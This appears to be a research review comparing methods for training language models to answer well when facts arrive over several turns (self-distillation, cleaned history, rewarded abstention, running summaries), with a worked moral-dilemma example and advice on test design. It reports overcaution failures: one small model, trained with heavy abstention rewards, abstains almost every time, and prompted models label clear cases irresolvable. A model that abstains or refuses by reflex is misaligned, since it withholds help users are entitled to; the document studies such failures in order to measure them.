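In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. *Found in Conversation* uses self-distillation, in which the two start as copies of the same model. The teacher receives all the pieces in one message, and the student receives them one per turn.

The researchers first trained the student model to wait until it had all the facts. They split school maths problems from the GSM8K collection into three to eight pieces and built practice conversations from them. In the scripted replies, the model holds off answering or asks for more information while facts are missing. Its early replies are vague because it can't yet tell what is missing. Later replies may ask for a particular fact if a judge model confirms that the user is going to supply it. The last reply solves the problem, and the researchers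 usually took it from the model's own correct solutions to the one-message version.

Self-distillation comes next. Each training step works like this:

1. The student reads the pieces one at a time and writes its own reply to every piece except the last.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the same pieces in one message and writes a solution.
3. Both copies go through that solution token by token. At each point the teacher predicts the next token given the single message, and the student predicts it given the conversation.
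4. Training adjusts the student so that its predictions move closer to the teacher's.

If *p* and *q* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each possible next token, and *m* is the average of the two, the loss at that point is

½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*).

In the snowball problem, the right answer is five hours and the tempting wrong answer is three. Suppose the teacher gives "five" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, and each puts the rest on "three". The loss is 0.10. It falls to 0.01 if the student raises its probability for "five" to 0.8, and to zero if the student matches the teacher's 0.9.

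The researchers trained five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on piecemeal maths problems rose by 20 to 27 points, which closed 75% to 100% of the gap with accuracy on problems given in one message. For Llama 3.1 8B, learning to wait raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding self-distillation with scripted replies in the earlier turns raised it to 60.0%. Letting the model write those replies itself raised it to 71.7%, so practice at recovering from its own replies seems to matter a good deal.

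The share of conversations in which the model still gave no answer after receiving every fact fell from 22.2% before training to 3.3% afterwards, so the model had not simply learned to hold back more. Telling the untrained model to wait lowered its accuracy from 44.7% to 31.3%. The trained model also coped with corrections, scoring 69.5% on 20 problems where the simulated user first gave wrong numbers and later corrected them, compared with 71.0% when the user made no mistakes.

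After further training on 45 to 201 examples, the models also improved on database queries and calls to software tools. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on queries and from 45.0% to 84.9% on tool calls. The extra examples taught the answer format for each task, so some of this gain does not come from the maths training. Training the original model on the same examples would show how much.

### Removing the model's own replies

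The self-distillation stage trains only the final answer. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the earlier replies. To check whether those replies reduce accuracy, the researchers replayed conversations from a model without this training and deleted all its earlier replies before it gave the final answer. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 78.0% on maths and from 16.8% to 54.5% on tool calls, and by about five points on database queries and Python functions. These gains are much larger than those in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, which kept the model's last reply and tested other models.

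During training, the student replies within the real conversation, which includes its own earlier replies. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, reads only the user's messages so far and gives a probability to each token of the student's reply. Training makes the student less likely to write text that the teacher would be unlikely to write. At the last turn, the teacher also reads a restatement of the complete task. About a fifth of the training steps use ordinary one-message prompts, to preserve the model's performance on them.

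Zheng and colleagues trained a separate version of each model for each of four tasks, with about 6,400 conversations per task. Averaged over the tasks, piecemeal accuracy rose from 52.8% to 66.1% for Qwen2.5 7B, while one-message accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, piecemeal accuracy rose from 50.7% to 66.1% and one-message accuracy from 71.2% to 73.6%. These results show improvement on the kind of task each version was trained on, but they do not show that the improvement transfers to new kinds.

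The method needs no answer key, which would be an advantage on moral questions. But the teacher has the same habits as the student, so if the model tends to guess when it reads two pieces of a problem with no earlier replies, the teacher will guess too, and the student will learn to guess.

### Rewarding a model for holding back

Rewarding a model only for right answers doesn't train it to say when it lacks a fact. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore also rewards abstaining. In about 90% of training conversations, the user reveals every piece, and the model gets 1 point if its final answer is correct. The other 10% stop before the user has revealed everything, and the model gets 1 point if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". In both cases, it otherwise gets 0.

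The model rarely gets long conversations right at first, which makes them hard to learn from, so training starts with whole problems and moves on to problems split into two pieces. It adds another piece whenever the average reward reaches 80% of its level on whole problems, up to five pieces, and then mixes the lengths at random. The training data were 1,000 maths problems and 1,000 programming problems.

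Before training, Qwen3 8B's score when given a task in pieces was 62.6% of its score when given the same pieces in one message, averaged over four tasks. After training, it was 75.1%. The model recognised that it couldn't answer in 33.5% of incomplete conversations before training and 73.4% after. Qwen2.5 7B improved on two tasks that were not in the training data, from 38.5% to 65.4% on database queries and from 35.0% to 49.3% on tool calls. One-message scores changed by less than four points on every task.

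The two rewards are hard to balance. In a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, training with no incomplete conversations lowered the abstention rate from 23.0% to 17.4%. When half of the conversations were incomplete, the rate rose to 92.8%, and the model's score on pieces was only 27.4% of its score on the whole because it abstained almost every time.

Training a model on conversations that are always incomplete until the last turn could also teach it to wait based on a turn's position rather than on whether facts are missing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a question has enough information. Detectors trained on single messages classified conversations as complete one or two turns too early in 74% to 98% of cases. Detectors trained on conversations did much better, scoring about 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and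 1 is perfect. But a rule based only on how far through the conversation the turn came also did much better than the single-message detectors.

### Replacing the history with a running summary

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, train a model to read a running summary in place of the earlier conversation. At each turn the model receives the question, its current summary and the new piece, and rewrites the summary in at most 256 tokens. At the end it answers from the question and the summary alone. Training rewards only a correct final answer and credits every summary in the conversation equally.

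Luo and colleagues trained two Qwen models on GSM8K. The larger one, with 4 billion parameters, improved from 37.0% to 87.7% on maths problems given in pieces, and from 26.0% to 63.8% on harder problems from a collection it had not trained on. It also got better at answering questions about long documents. The starting scores exaggerate the gains somewhat, because the untrained models had to work in an unfamiliar format with a limit on reply length. But when given the full history, the models that had practised summarising still beat models trained on the full history by 15 to 36 points. The practice seems to have improved how the models use a conversation, even when they don't need a summary.

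*Lost with a Map* (2026) suggests a reason. In eight models, a user's original and revised requests often both remained accessible internally, and the errors came from failing to act on the current one. A good summary removes the outdated request.

### How much does each method recover?

These are accuracy percentages on school maths problems, before and after training. In the one-message column, the scores for self-distillation and rewarded abstention come from the pieces joined together, while those for cleaned history come from the original problem. The summary paper's tables don't include one-message scores after training.

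| Method | Model | In pieces | In one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 → 78.7 | 85.0 → 82.6 |
| Self-distillation | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 → 71.7 | 71.5 → 72.3 |
| Cleaned history | Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5 → 82.5 | 89.1 → 90.3 |
| Cleaned history | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.3 → 79.2 | 83.7 → 83.9 |
| Rewarded abstention | Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8 → 79.2 | 82.2 → 83.4 |
| Running summary | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 19.9 → 79.9 | – |
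| Running summary | Qwen3 4B | 37.0 → 87.7 | – |

On Qwen2.5 7B, self-distillation closed 76% of the original gap, cleaned history 65% and rewarded abstention 87%. I would not rank the methods by these figures, because the studies used different simulated users and test sets (103 problems for self-distillation, 1,319 for cleaned history), and the same untrained model starts at 58.9% in one study and 70.5% in another. Their agreement is more informative, since three different training signals each recovered most of the performance the model had lost, with little loss in its one-message performance. All the models are small, and nobody has published the same comparison for a leading model of late 2026.

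### Which verdict should the student copy?

A moral dilemma has no answer key, so methods that reward correct answers have nothing to check a verdict against, and *Found in Conversation* would lose the filter that keeps wrong solutions out of its practice conversations. The developer can only use the model's own verdict on the full case as the reference. That verdict may be wrong, and consistency training can entrench a fault the model already has.

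The full-information verdict may also depend on how the tester obtained it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* made 130 comparisons between one session and separate prompts, and 72% of them showed a statistically significant difference.

Tennant and colleagues found no clear order effect when the model read everything in one message, which favours a teacher that reads it that way. A teacher that reads the user's messages as separate turns, as the one with the cleaned history does, might keep some of the recency effect that the training is meant to remove.

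### A training set from one dilemma

Suppose we add a third fact to the barking and the bereavement in Nadia's case. She has asked her neighbour twice to keep the dog quiet at night, and he refused. The table shows how often a model advises her to report him when it reads the facts in one message. The rates are invented, and each is an average over the possible orders of the facts.

| Facts given | Possible deliveries | Advises reporting | Target for the reply |
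|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the question | 1 | 30% | Ask what the problem is |
| Barking | 1 | 45% | Ask whether she has talked to him |
| Bereavement | 1 | 5% | Ask why she wants to report him |
| Refusal | 1 | 60% | Give provisional advice to report |
| Barking, bereavement | 4 | 20% | Ask whether she has talked to him |
| Barking, refusal | 4 | 90% | Give provisional advice to report |
| Bereavement, refusal | 4 | 40% | Ask how bad the noise is |
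| All three | 24 | 70% | Advise reporting 70% of the time |

This one dilemma yields 40 conversations. Of the 24 complete deliveries, the teacher reads the six that put everything in one message, and the student trains on the other 18. If the teacher's rates in the six orders are 80%, 75%, 70%, 70%, 65% and 60%, their average is a reasonable target. If they range from 20% to 95%, order has a strong effect that the average doesn't show, and the developer should probably leave the case out.

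For the incomplete versions, the target response is a question if the missing facts would reverse the most common verdict, and provisional advice otherwise. This rule uses hindsight, so the developer also has to check that a sensible adviser could have noticed the gap. Such an adviser could think to ask "Have you talked to him?", but hardly anyone would think to ask whether the neighbour is the landlord's brother. If that is the missing fact, the model should give advice based on the two facts it has and change it if the third comes up.

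A maths problem is complete at a definite point, but someone could always add another relevant fact to a dilemma. A model that keeps asking questions is useless to Nadia, so the training set needs conversations in which the user says "that's all I know" and the model has to give a judgment. It also needs complete cases that continue with small talk and incomplete ones that run for many turns, so that the model can't tell whether a case is complete by counting turns.

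*Consistency Is Not Validity* screens dilemmas with a logic program that checks whether either of two duties could be fulfilled, but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. This removes cases with an easy compromise, but finding a compromise is often the best moral advice. The check also can't represent one duty outweighing the other.

### Safety decisions need a different teacher

In a safety conversation, a teacher that is given every message is poorly suited to training the earlier replies, because it has information that the student could not have had. Suppose a developer trained the first reply to the user who asked about changing a lock, using a teacher whose input already mentioned the former partner. The student would learn to treat everyone who asks about locks with suspicion. The teacher with the cleaned history suits this case better, because its input includes only what the user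 has said so far. But that input leaves out the help the model has already given, which affects what the model should do next.

Even a teacher that reads everything at once may comply with a harmful request, so a developer would have to remove the conversations where it does. Zheng and colleagues warn that their method could make harmful aims more persistent and that their tests do not show how a trained model handles refusals.

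Running summaries could also lose details that become important later. In the maths experiments, the model receives the question at every turn, so it can select what is relevant. In an open conversation, a model trained to keep only what helps with the current question could drop an early sign of distress that matters for a later one.

### What would a convincing test need?

Training could lower a model's flip rate by teaching it to ignore late messages or to answer "it depends", so the test should include new facts that ought to change the verdict. People should choose these facts, and decide which way each should move the verdict, before seeing any of the model's answers. Each fact should appear early in some conversations and late in others. For comparison, the test should also include details that ought not to change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a model alter exactly one morally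 irrelevant detail, such as the weather or the time of day, and no more than a tenth of the text. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a steady verdict proves little if the change was too weak to sway anyone, so it also adds details that would matter morally in another situation. In Nadia's case, such a detail might be that her brother once broke a promise.

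The tester should count how often the model asks for more information after it has everything, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how often it calls a clear case undecidable. A test that counts only reversed verdicts can miss new errors. *Consistency Is Not Validity* found that with four chosen examples in the prompt and no training, swapping the options reversed the model's verdict 2.1% of the time, down from 14.3%. But the model then called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from 5, and accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of advice posts, up from 5.2%.

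The test dilemmas should be new to the model and preferably come from another source, with different numbers of facts and different divisions into turns. A second model should train for as long on the same training dilemmas, with each dilemma given in a single message. If its flip rate falls as much, the piecemeal training is not the reason for the fall. The test also has to be large enough to detect a change. With 200 dilemmas in each of two separate samples, a fall from 15% to 10% is only about one and a half standard errors. Using the same test dilemmas before and after training, and repeating each conversation, would make the comparison more sensitive.

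Finally, the tester should compare the one-message verdicts before and after training, because the gap between one-message and piecemeal verdicts can also narrow when the one-message verdicts get worse. In *Found in Conversation*, the smallest model's accuracy on piecemeal maths rose from 39.2% to 60.4%, but its accuracy when the pieces were joined into one message fell from 60.2% to 52.6%. Such a fall is easy to see in maths, but on a dilemma the model could just look more consistent.
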